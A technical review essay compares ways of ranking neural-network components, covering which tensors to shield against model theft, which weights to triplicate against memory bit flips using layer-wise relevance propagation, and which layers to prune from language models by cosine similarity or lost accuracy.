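On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, TensorShield shielded about 8% of the weights. Shielding four deep layers covered over 85% of the weights and still failed to stop the theft. TensorShield chose tensors in both shallow and deep layers, which explains why rules based on depth do badly.

Across all the networks and datasets, the stolen copies were on average 1.03 times as accurate as copies stolen under full shielding. The protected ResNet18 took 0.124 seconds to classify a CIFAR-100 image on the faster device, compared with 0.299 seconds when the whole model ran inside the TEE. Part of the speedup came from a separate step that decides where each tensor runs.

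TensorShield uses a different ranking against a second threat, membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. The risk here comes from the signals that pass between tensors, so Sun and colleagues score each signal by how differently it behaves for training examples and new ones. They measure this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. In ResNet18 on one dataset, they had to mask only the signals of the last two tensors.

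### What the two factors contribute

TensorShield's ranking differs from ElasticTrainer's in two ways, the average over weights and attention transition, and Sun and colleagues report no test with only one of these changes. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, TensorShield left out five tensors that ElasticTrainer's ranking had included. Sun and colleagues attribute three of the omissions to attention transition and two to size.

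The two large tensors could account for most of the saving. Each of ResNet18's three largest tensors has 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights, or about 2.4 million, a fifth of the network. Leaving out one of them saves more than the average advantage of 17.62 points over ElasticTrainer.

Dividing by n may also help for a reason unrelated to theft. It turns the score into importance per weight, and choosing the items with the most value per unit of a limited resource is a standard way to maximize total value. Sun and colleagues judge the rankings by how many weights they shield, so such a rule has an advantage even if it contains no information about what a thief can relearn. Ranking by the first factor alone would show how much attention transition adds, and ranking tensors from smallest to largest would be another useful comparison.

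Testing the score directly would also take little computing. The thief in these simulations has less than 1% of the training data, which for CIFAR-100 is under 500 images. Simulating a theft with 100 passes over 500 images takes about as much computing as one pass over the full training set of 50,000. Shielding each of ResNet18's 21 tensors in turn and simulating a theft each time would therefore take about as much computing as 21 full passes, while Sun and colleagues trained the private model for 100.

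The results would show whether the tensors with high criticality scores are those whose absence hurts a thief most, much as Molchanov and colleagues checked gradient scores against removal effects. They might not give a better ranking, though. If a thief can use the other tensors to retrain any single missing one, all 21 effects could be near zero, like the removal effects in the toy function min(a + b, 1).

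### Other attackers

TensorShield's limit on the thief's accuracy holds for the attack used to set it. An attacker with more data, or one who adapts to the defence, might recover more from the same exposed tensors, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this. Li and colleagues argue that private training probably spreads private information through all of a model's weights, which would make it hard to isolate by selecting tensors afterwards. TensorShield's results don't refute this, because the exposed 92% of ResNet18 could contain private information that Knockoff Nets doesn't exploit.

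The best score can depend heavily on the attack, as a related problem shows. When several parties train a model together, they send each other gradients, which an eavesdropper can sometimes use to reconstruct the training text. Encrypting all the gradients takes a lot of computation, so engineers encrypt only the most revealing ones. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares four scores for choosing them. The table shows the smallest share of gradients that had to be encrypted under each score to protect GPT-2's training sentences from two attacks.

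| Score | LAMP | DAGER |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the gradient to the input | not reached | 0.5% |
| Gradient times weight | 50% | 4% |
| Size of the gradient | 10% | 1% |
| Size of the weight | not reached | 0.2% |

Ranking by weight size failed against LAMP but worked best against DAGER. LAMP searches for text that would produce the observed gradients, while DAGER uses an exact calculation. Gu and colleagues suggest that DAGER relies on a small part of the gradients in the attention layers, where large weights tend to be. They tested only five sentences per dataset against LAMP and ten against DAGER, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large.

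Encrypting all the attention layers, another obvious choice, was not enough. They held 23% of the gradients, but the LAMP attack still recovered text with an average word overlap of 0.71 with the original, far above the target of 0.2. Encrypting 10% of the gradients, chosen by size, met the target. These experiments tested protection of the training data, not the model, so they don't show which score works best against model theft.

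### Selective encryption with a simpler score

In *TT-SEAL*, Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026) aimed to protect the model itself. They assumed that an attacker can read a device's main memory but not its processor chip, so the device stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them on the chip. Decrypting all the weights took 58% of the running time for ResNet-18. They wanted to encrypt only part of a network that they had compressed by splitting each large tensor into a chain of small ones, called cores.

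Their score contains no comparison with a public ancestor. For a core G, it combines the gradients of the loss L and the output y:

score of G = (1/μ) × √(average of ‖∂L/∂G‖² + ‖∂y/∂G‖²)

where μ is the average size of the cores in the same layer. This measures sensitivity to small changes, the third meaning of "matters". With it, Min and colleagues encrypted between 4.89% and 15.92% of the parameters in three image classifiers and achieved protection comparable to full encryption. Decryption fell to 2.76% of ResNet-18's running time.

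An older rule, which encrypts the weights with the largest total size first, had to encrypt about 50% of an uncompressed ResNet-18 to protect it. On the compressed version, the rule failed even with more than 90% encrypted. Min and colleagues attribute this to compression removing most of the network's redundancy, so that each remaining weight reveals more.

They again set the cut-off by simulating a theft. They encrypt cores, starting with the lowest scores, until the copy's accuracy is at most three percentage points above its accuracy under full encryption. The total score of the encrypted cores becomes the threshold, and an algorithm then looks for the smallest set of cores that reaches that total.

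Suppose that cores A, B and C have scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and contain 10,000, 40,000 and 5,000 weights. If encrypting A and B is enough, the threshold is their total score of 0.5, and meeting it this way requires encrypting 50,000 weights. The algorithm then selects C alone, which also has a score of 0.5 but requires encrypting only 5,000.

This step assumes that scores add up, so that shielding any two sets of tensors with the same total score protects the model equally well. Ancona and colleagues' result on removing subsets gives reason to doubt this assumption for any nonlinear network. After choosing their sets, Min and colleagues tested them against attacks, which is better evidence of protection than the total score.

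TT-SEAL makes it less likely that attention transition is essential. Min and colleagues also arrived at a small protected share using a plain sensitivity score, once they had added a simulated theft and accounted for size. But they used compressed networks, a looser limit and a different attack, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Transformers and designs without a ranking

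Sun and colleagues focused on convolutional networks because these made up 87.7% of the models in a 2019 survey of Android apps. They didn't test transformers, and left language models to later work. Attention transition wouldn't transfer directly because it relies on Grad-CAM's heatmaps, which need feature maps laid out over an image.

In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) argue that selection methods for image classifiers are poorly suited to language models, which spread information over many layers, heads and token positions. They choose what to shield by type of component instead of by score. Their system shields the attention projections, the feed-forward blocks and any small adapter layers that hold the results of private training, and leaves the simple arithmetic between them exposed. Feed-forward blocks alone hold most of a typical model's parameters, so this comes close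 to shielding the whole model. The system ran 4.7 times as fast as a version entirely inside protected hardware.

Their security test provides little evidence about whether they chose the right components. They tested a LLaMA-2 prototype with only four layers against an attacker who learned from the model's answers without using any exposed weights. Shielding can't stop that kind of attack. The system also slightly altered the answers, which is the more likely reason the attacker's copy got worse.

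Another approach is to disguise all the weights mathematically, so that the fast, unprotected processor can use them without revealing them. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this for models up to GPT-2, which then took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as without protection. This design doesn't require scoring any components, but it is secure only if attackers can't undo the disguise. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several published disguises share a weakness when the attacker has the public ancestor. This matters for partial shielding too, since TensorShield disguises some critical tensors and runs them outside the TEE when that is faster.

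Li and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, keeps the public ancestor's weights unchanged and attaches new parts, called slices, which are the only parts that learn from private data. This removes the need to find the private information afterwards. The slices start out large, and the system prunes them as far as it can without losing much accuracy. Shielding only the slices protected the model as well as shielding everything, with about a tenth of the computation. The company has to choose this design before training, while TensorShield can protect a model that is already trained.

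## Choosing which weights to protect against memory faults

Radiation, ageing and manufacturing defects sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory. If that bit is part of a weight, the network calculates with the wrong number. The classic protection is triple modular redundancy, which keeps three copies of a value and takes a majority vote. If each copy goes wrong independently with a small probability p, the vote fails with probability about 3p², so a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 3 in 100 million.

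Storing three copies of a whole network adds 200% to its memory, so engineers look for the few weights that most need protection. The problem resembles choosing which tensors to shield from theft, except that a faulty weight stays in the network with a changed value, while a thief's copy lacks the shielded tensors. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, chose the weights with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method designed to explain image classifiers.

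### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP to show which pixels had led to a classification. It starts with the network's output score and passes it backward one layer at a time. If neuron i has output aᵢ and feeds neuron j through the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule divides the relevance Rⱼ of neuron j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

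Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ

Neuron i's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the neurons it feeds. The shares of each Rⱼ add up to Rⱼ, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In practice, conservation is only approximate, because bias terms absorb some of the relevance (*Playing the network backward*, 2026).

Conservation doesn't keep the individual shares small. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −4, which sum to 1. A relevance of 1 then splits into 3, 2 and −4. If the last contribution were −4.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the same relevance would split into 30, 20 and −49.

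Two variants limit this effect. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of the sum, to keep it away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)), where zⱼ = Σₖ zₖⱼ

The gamma rule gives positive weights extra influence by replacing each wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ + γ × max(wᵢⱼ, 0). As γ grows, negative weights count for less, until only positive contributions receive relevance. The table applies these rules to the same three inputs, assuming their outputs are positive.

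| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.11 | −1.78 | 1 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

These settings are realistic. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in its classification layer, and *HiLRP* (2026) uses γ = 0.25 throughout a vision transformer. The choice of rule can change a ranking. When the inputs are ranked by absolute relevance, the third comes first under the first three rules and last under the fourth.

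Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the basic LRP rule makes a neuron's relevance Rᵢ equal to its activation aᵢ times its gradient. To see this, let cᵢ = Rᵢ/aᵢ. The rule then becomes cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ over the active neurons j, which is the chain rule for the gradient. For these networks, LRP gives different numbers only when the user chooses another rule.

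Transformers need their own rules because attention and layer normalisation, a rescaling step, break conservation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) restores conservation by treating the attention weights and the scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes a later method, AttnLRP, that also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys.

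### Relevance as a pruning score

In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to prune image classifiers. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 at the correct label, so that high-confidence predictions counted no more than low-confidence ones, and propagated relevance only through positive contributions. They then summed the relevance within each filter and repeatedly removed the 5% of filters with the lowest scores.

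Conservation let them compare filters in different layers without the rescaling that Molchanov and colleagues needed. But because it gives every layer the same total relevance, it also assumes that all layers are equally important overall. A filter in a layer of 64 therefore gets eight times as much relevance on average as one in a layer of 512, regardless of how removing either one affects the network.

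Ranking filters by LRP worked well when Yeom and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 that classified 15 kinds of scene. After they removed 55% of its filters, retraining after each step, accuracy fell from 88.28% to 85.38% with LRP and to 80.26% with gradient times activation. On VGG-16, the gap between the two methods was only one point. LRP's advantage was larger without retraining. With ten images from each of three categories, it beat gradient times activation by up to 61.8 points on ResNet-18 and up to 9.6 points on VGG-16.

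A network could also lose neurons other than those LRP ranked lowest. On three toy problems, removing the neurons ranked lowest by weight size also preserved training accuracy fairly well. The lowest 250 of 3,000 neurons under the two rankings overlapped by at most 9.8%, close to the 8.3% expected by chance.

In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to vision transformers and tuned the LRP rules for pruning. The settings that gave the best explanations were not always the best for pruning. They also tested whether to rank by signed relevance, which removes components with negative relevance first, or by absolute relevance, which removes those near zero first. In the example above, removing the input with a relevance of −4 would raise the sum from 1 to 5, a larger change than removing either of the others.

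Much of the same team applied LRP to language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), and *RelP* uses it to approximate activation patching. But *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning, attribution scores based on the answer token saturate, and pruning by them destroys reasoning accuracy. Perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, barely changes, so checking it alone would miss the damage.

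### Tripling the most relevant weights

*Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (2019) describes earlier methods that used LRP to estimate how well neurons tolerate faults and to find critical layers. Soroush and colleagues later applied LRP to single weights. A natural score for a weight is the relevance that passes through it, Rᵢ←ⱼ. They used the basic rule for ReLU layers, the epsilon rule for fully connected layers and the gamma rule for convolutions, then triplicated the 1% of weights with the highest scores.

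They first flipped bits in two unprotected networks, AlexNet on handwritten digits (MNIST) and VGG16 on small photographs (CIFAR-10). In both, faults in the most relevant weights did the most damage, followed by faults in the largest weights and then faults in random weights.

The next experiment compared three ways of choosing which 1% of the weights to triplicate. When LRP chose them, AlexNet lost at most 2% of its accuracy. Accuracy fell below 30% when the largest weights were chosen, and fell further when the weights were chosen at random. LRP also did best on VGG16.

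The second comparison is weaker than it looks. The published algorithm flips bits only in the top 1% of weights by relevance, the same weights it has tripled. If all three methods faced those faults, LRP had to win, because it protected every weight under attack while the others protected only the ones that were also on their own lists. If each method faced faults in its own tripled weights, all three should have done well. Faults spread over the whole network would have missed the protected weights 99% of the time under any method. The reported gap best fits the first case.

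A separate test did use random faults. Soroush and colleagues compared how much memory each method needed to keep the accuracy loss within 5% at a fault rate of 10⁻⁴. They report an overhead of 1% for LRP on both networks, against 21% on AlexNet and 16% on VGG16 for weight size. (Two extra copies of 1% of the weights would add 2%, so the figure may count the weights and not the copies.)

Such a small overhead seems unlikely to stop random faults in all bits. In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) flipped random bits in an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy fell from 72.8% to 51.16% at a 200 times lower fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping three copies of 1% of the weights would have prevented only about 1% of those faults. The two experiments used different tasks and versions of AlexNet, but a more likely explanation for the discrepancy is that they flipped different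 bits.

### What a flipped bit does to a weight

The algorithm that Soroush and colleagues published always flips bit 29, counting from 0. They describe this as a significant disturbance, but the standard 32-bit format implies that it usually makes a weight almost disappear. The format stores a number as

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + m)

where bit 31 holds the sign s, bits 30 to 23 hold the exponent E, and the remaining bits hold the fraction m, called the mantissa. A weight of 0.01 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁷, so E is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping bit 29 changes the second digit from 1 to 0, which lowers E by 64 and divides the weight by 2⁶⁴. Flipping bit 30 changes the first digit from 0 to 1, which raises E by 128 and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

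| Bit flipped in 0.01 | Part of the number | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | sign | −0.01 |
| 30 | highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| 29 | second exponent bit | 5.4 × 10⁻²² |
| 23 | lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| 22 | highest mantissa bit | 0.0139 |

Every weight between 2⁻⁶³ and 2 in size has a 1 in bit 29, so the same thing happens to nearly all weights in a typical network. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) reports that in the language model T5, the second to fifth exponent bits were 0 in only about 1% of cases.

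The published fault test is therefore close to an ablation test. It supports the claim that LRP identifies weights whose removal hurts the network, as the pruning experiments did for filters. Such a ranking could help protect against memory cells that get stuck at zero. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, set 40% of the weights in a small digit classifier to zero at random. Average accuracy over five runs was 70.41%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so accuracy depended heavily on which weights the faults hit.

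Even so, the reported damage seems too large for faults in bit 29. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so the top 1% is 600,000 weights. At a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per weight, the algorithm would set about 60 of those to nearly zero, yet Soroush and colleagues report that protection improved reliability by over 60% at that rate. The experiments may have flipped different bits, or more bits, than the algorithm specifies.

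Relevance measures what a weight contributes now, but the damage from a memory fault also depends on the weight's new value. When a weight changes from w to w′, the input to the next neuron changes by a(w′ − w), where a is the output of the previous neuron. If w′ is almost zero, the change is about −aw, which removes the contribution aw that LRP starts from. A flipped sign changes the input by −2aw, so the current contribution is still a good guide. But flipping bit 30 of a 32-bit floating-point weight turns 0.000001 into 3.4 × 10³², enough to overwhelm every other input. The same flip turns a weight of exactly zero, which has no relevance, into 2.

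Flips in bit 30 seem to cause most of the serious damage. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) found that this bit accounted for about 93% of the flips that lowered accuracy by more than 10% in one small network, and 91% in another. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) had already traced the worst damage to exponent bits that flip from 0 to 1, since a flip from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight.

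However, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) found that flipping the signs of a few chosen large weights in image classifiers usually did more harm than flipping their highest exponent bits. Flips can also partly offset each other. In one network, two sign flips lowered accuracy by 81%, but adding a third in the same convolution kernel reduced the drop to 47%.

Engineers can therefore rank bits as well as weights. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) points out that ranking the weights first and then the bits within them can miss the most damaging bit, which may belong to a weight of only moderate importance. Storing three copies of bit 30 in every weight would add two bits to each 32-bit weight, increasing memory by 6.25%. If all the weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, bit 30 is always 0, and the hardware could force it to 0 instead. Soroush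 and colleagues object that protecting selected bits leaves the rest of the weight exposed, which is a fair objection where sign flips do a lot of harm.

### Ranking by injected faults

The most direct way to find vulnerable components is to cause faults and measure the damage. Trying every bit of AlexNet would take almost two billion runs, so researchers usually sample the faults and rank larger components. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, ranked the feature maps of image classifiers. They assumed that the memory already had protection and simulated errors in the calculations, each of which corrupted one value in a feature map. Their score is

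vulnerability = chance that an error starts in the map × chance that it changes the predicted label

They estimated the first probability from the map's share of the network's multiplications and the second by injecting errors. Because most errors don't change the label, they also tried replacing the second probability with the average absolute change in the loss. This gave a stable ranking with fewer injections, since even an error that leaves the label unchanged usually changes the loss slightly.

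Mahmoud and colleagues then tested six faster scores that need no injections. They measured how far each ranking's curve of cumulative vulnerability was from a reference curve based on injections with other images. The average distance was 0.004 for the loss-based injection score and 0.067 for the size of the gradient, the best of the six. On ResNet50, 2,048 injections per map took 35.5 hours, while computing the gradient took 2.5 hours. But 256 injections per map gave nearly the same ranking and should take about 4.4 hours.

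It makes sense that a plain gradient did well here, because an error that replaces an activation a with an unrelated value a′ changes the output by roughly the gradient times (a′ − a). This change can be large even when a is zero, in which case gradient times activation and relevance would both be zero. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test LRP. The errors they injected also stayed within the normal range of values, so their results don't cover faults in bit 30, which can push values far outside that range.

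In their ranking, fewer than a third of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the vulnerability on average, which made selective protection worthwhile. In SqueezeNet, a small classifier, duplicating the most vulnerable maps caught 90% of the errors with less than 30% extra computation.

In *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined a ranking of neurons with a ranking of bits. Their networks used 8-bit integers, so no bit flip could multiply a value by 2¹²⁸. Their best designs protected the highest bit of every neuron, plus one or two more bits in the 5% of neurons with the largest gradients. When they protected more of the high bits in every neuron, the share of neurons given extra protection made very little difference to accuracy.

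Hoang and colleagues protected networks without ranking their weights. They noticed that damaging faults produce unusually large activations, so they set any activation above a threshold to zero, with a separate threshold for each layer. At the same fault rate, AlexNet's accuracy was 69.36% with the thresholds and 51.16% without them. The method required no extra copies of the weights.

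## Choosing which layers to remove from a language model

Engineers can make a language model smaller and faster by deleting whole layers, each with its attention heads and feed-forward block. This is easy to do because a layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so when a layer is removed, the stream can pass straight to the next one. There are too many combinations of layers to test, so engineers need to rank the layers by importance.

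### Critical and ambient layers

An early test of whole layers reset them instead of deleting them. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and then returned one layer's weights to the random values they had before training. They tested the network as it was, without retraining it. They called a layer ambient if accuracy barely changed and critical if it dropped. (TensorShield's "critical" meant something else, namely that a thief can't easily relearn or download the tensor.)

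In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. VGG networks also had their critical layers near the input, while ResNets had them spread across the network. Wider networks were more robust to resets, and harder tasks made more layers critical. The distance a layer's weights moved during training, which is easy to compute, didn't predict which layers were critical.

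An ambient layer may still be useful. In the digit network, giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance, even for layers that had worked well when reset to their original random weights. The other layers had probably learned to use those original values. Most residual blocks in ResNets tolerated both the original and new random weights, perhaps because most of the signal bypasses these blocks, as it does in a transformer's residual stream.

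Layers that can be reset one at a time with little harm usually can't all be reset together. Resetting a single residual block of a 152-layer ResNet raised its error rate on small photographs from 8.54% to 8.74% on average, but resetting all such blocks at once did far more harm. Zhang and colleagues could reset up to about half of the blocks together if they chose them better, for example by taking every other block.

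### The cosine-similarity score

Resetting or removing layers takes a separate test for each one. The score now in wide use on language models needs only one forward pass per text for all the layers:

score of layer l = 1 − average of (x_l · x_(l+1)) / (‖x_l‖ × ‖x_(l+1)‖)

Here x_l is the residual stream vector that enters layer l at some token, and x_(l+1) is the vector that leaves it. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average is over tokens and texts. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near zero, and the assumption is that the model works without it.

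*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) called this score Block Influence and deleted the lowest-scoring layers. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 55.0 to 52.2 (or 54.7 in the paper's detailed results). When layers were removed one at a time, perplexity rose more for those with higher Block Influence.

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) scored runs of consecutive layers by the angle between the vector entering a run and the vector leaving it, then deleted the run with the smallest angle. *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scored attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers separately. Removing half of Llama-2-70B's 80 attention sublayers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 73.9 to 71.5 and made it 48% faster.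 Removing only 16 feed-forward sublayers lowered the average to 65.9.

The score ignores the vector's length, so a layer that doubled the vector without changing its direction would score zero. *FinerCut* (2024) points out this weakness in angular distance generally. But ignoring length seems to make the ranking stable. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) reports that cosine similarity always selected the same layers on different pre-training data.

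### Conclusions about depth and reasoning

In most models, the lowest scores belong to the deeper layers, except for the last one or few. Men and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Most current language models rescale the input to each sublayer, so each layer adds a vector of roughly constant length, while the stream itself keeps growing. In an untrained model, its length after L layers is proportional to √L. Suppose that each layer adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to a stream of length √L. Then

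score = 1 − √(L / (L + 1))

This score is 0.11 after 4 layers and 0.012 after 40. Men and colleagues take the result as a sign that deep layers may matter little. It also means that part of the pattern comes from the architecture and would appear before training. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, likewise found that attention sublayers are redundant even in randomly initialised models. Removing a layer that turns its input only slightly can still have little effect, but a low score in a deep layer is weak evidence about what that layer learned in training.

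Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven models and then "healed" most of the damage with a little extra training. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat at first and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. This happened after they had removed about half of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B and 20% in Qwen models. But removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Having to write out many tokens didn't seem to cause the drop on GSM8K, because MMLU accuracy was also robust when the model wrote out its reasoning first. They inferred that shallow layers probably store knowledge, while deeper layers matter for reasoning.

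Gromov and colleagues also have evidence about depth that doesn't depend on the score. They deleted the deepest layers, except the last one, without scoring any. Before healing, this worked much worse than using the score, but after healing the two methods gave similar results.

Removing layers can seriously damage a model without lowering its MMLU score. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of the layers from a compressed Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. Removing the same share of layers from the uncompressed model lowered its summarization score from 19.4 to 0.67.

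### A low score on an essential layer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (May 2026) that a low score doesn't guarantee that a layer can be removed safely. For any set of labelled examples and any positive number, however small, there is a transformer that classifies every example correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has that number as its score. Removing this layer makes every answer wrong.

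For example, suppose the stream starts at (10, 0, 0) and the correct answer is "yes", which the model gives if the second number ends up larger than the first. Layer A adds 0.1 to the second number. Layer B adds 10 to the third number, which no other part of the model uses. Layer C multiplies the second number by 1,000, so the stream ends at (10, 100, 10).

| Layer removed | Its score | Final vector without it | Answer |
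|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00005 | (10, 0, 10) | wrong |
| B | 0.29 | (10, 100, 0) | right |
| C | 0.85 | (10, 0.1, 10) | wrong |

Layer B scores almost 6,000 times as high as layer A, but only A matters. The score is local, so it doesn't measure what later layers do with a change. Gradient times activation would rank the two layers correctly. The gradient of the gap between the second and first numbers is 1,000 where A writes and zero where B writes, so A scores 100 and B scores 0.

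Hinostroza and colleagues built the networks in their proof by hand, so the theorem doesn't establish that training produces layers like A. To test whether it does, they took three trained models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and removed each layer in turn, except the first two and last two, which are obviously important. They measured accuracy on ten datasets.

If the score worked perfectly, its correlation with the change in accuracy would be −1, because removing a high-scoring layer should lower accuracy most. The correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The worst case was layer 16 of OLMo, which had a low score. Without it, the model lost 66% of its accuracy on average and did no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

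In a place-by-place comparison of the two rankings, the cosine score put a layer in the wrong place in 93.8% of cases, and in a substantially wrong place in 53.6%. The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because a good ranking that was often off by one place would also do badly. With 28 layers, a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The second figure is more informative, though it depends on which errors count as substantial. Some of the disagreement may also come from noise in the accuracy ranking, as with attention heads.

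Even so, OLMo's layer 16 is hard to dismiss, and it is a reason not to read the score as a description of what layers do. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (September 2026) still reads it this way, labeling reasoning layers "idle" if the cosine similarity between adjacent layers is above 95%. Layer A in the example has a similarity of 99.995%, so this rule would label it idle.

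### Ranking layers by lost accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose ranking layers by the removal effect itself, measured in accuracy:

relevance of layer l = 1 − (accuracy without l − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Any accuracy below chance counts as chance. If a model scores 80% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and removing a layer lowers its score to 36%, that layer's relevance is 1 − (36 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 0.8. A negative relevance means the model does better without the layer.

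When layers are ranked by how much removing them changes accuracy, their importance depends a great deal on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered its accuracy by about 41% on mathematics instructions but by only about 1% on programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised its accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics set and lowered it by about 6% on the programming set. Earlier, comparing cosine scores across datasets had led He and colleagues to conclude that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task.

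A statistical test confirmed that relevance varies more between datasets than the cosine score does, but noisy accuracy measurements would also produce extra variation. Pruning gives better evidence that relevance depends on the dataset. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of Llama-3-8B, choosing the layers by accuracy on one benchmark's training set, and tested the pruned model on other benchmarks. On MMLU, the model pruned for MMLU scored 63.0, while the model pruned for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, scored 27.8, close to guessing. Layers chosen on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, worked well for most of the other tasks, but no other benchmark was a good guide for MMLU or for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

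The conclusion about reasoning also changed. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated Gromov and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3-8B and saw much the same pattern when they ranked layers by the cosine score. But when they ranked layers by accuracy on each task's training set, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, compared with about 79% for the full model. So the early decline on HellaSwag came largely from removing the wrong layers.

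The GSM8K result challenges the original claim less, because the model could lose only two layers before accuracy fell noticeably. The two experiments also removed layers differently. Gromov and colleagues deleted one continuous run of layers, while Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layers one by one and rescored the rest each time. When they used this procedure with the cosine score, accuracy on HellaSwag also declined less abruptly. The revised picture is that a model doesn't need every layer for tasks like HellaSwag, but still seems to need most of them for school mathematics.

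### General-purpose pruning

The score that takes less compute works better when nobody knows what the model will be used for. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on eight benchmarks with 25% of its layers removed. The full model averaged 70.0.

| Examples used to score the layers | Cosine score | Accuracy-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Training set of the benchmark being tested | 59.5 | 67.5 |
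| A mixture from all eight training sets | 60.1 | 65.0 |
| One of the eight training sets, averaged over all choices | about 60 | 60.3 |
| C4, a collection of web text | 59.7 | 50.2 |

Accuracy-based ranking does clearly better than the cosine score if the calibration set resembles the task. Part of this advantage comes from optimising accuracy, which the benchmarks also measure, but that is what an engineer with a known task wants. When calibrated on one unrelated benchmark, accuracy-based ranking does about as well as the cosine score, and when calibrated on web text, it does much worse. Ranking by the cosine score gives results near 60 whichever calibration examples are used.

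Hinostroza and colleagues attribute the poor result on C4 to the mismatch between web text and the benchmarks. Their accuracy score may also have contributed because it provides less information than the cosine score. It checks only the last token of each text, so 1,500 texts yield 1,500 right-or-wrong results, while the cosine score uses every token.

There is also a reason the cosine score might suit general use. Layer B in the example is useless because nothing uses the number it writes. In a real model, a change that doesn't matter for one task may be essential for another, so fewer large changes are useless when the model has to handle many tasks. However, the benchmarks in the table are all multiple-choice tests, and Men and colleagues' results on summaries suggest that a pruned model may be much worse at writing.

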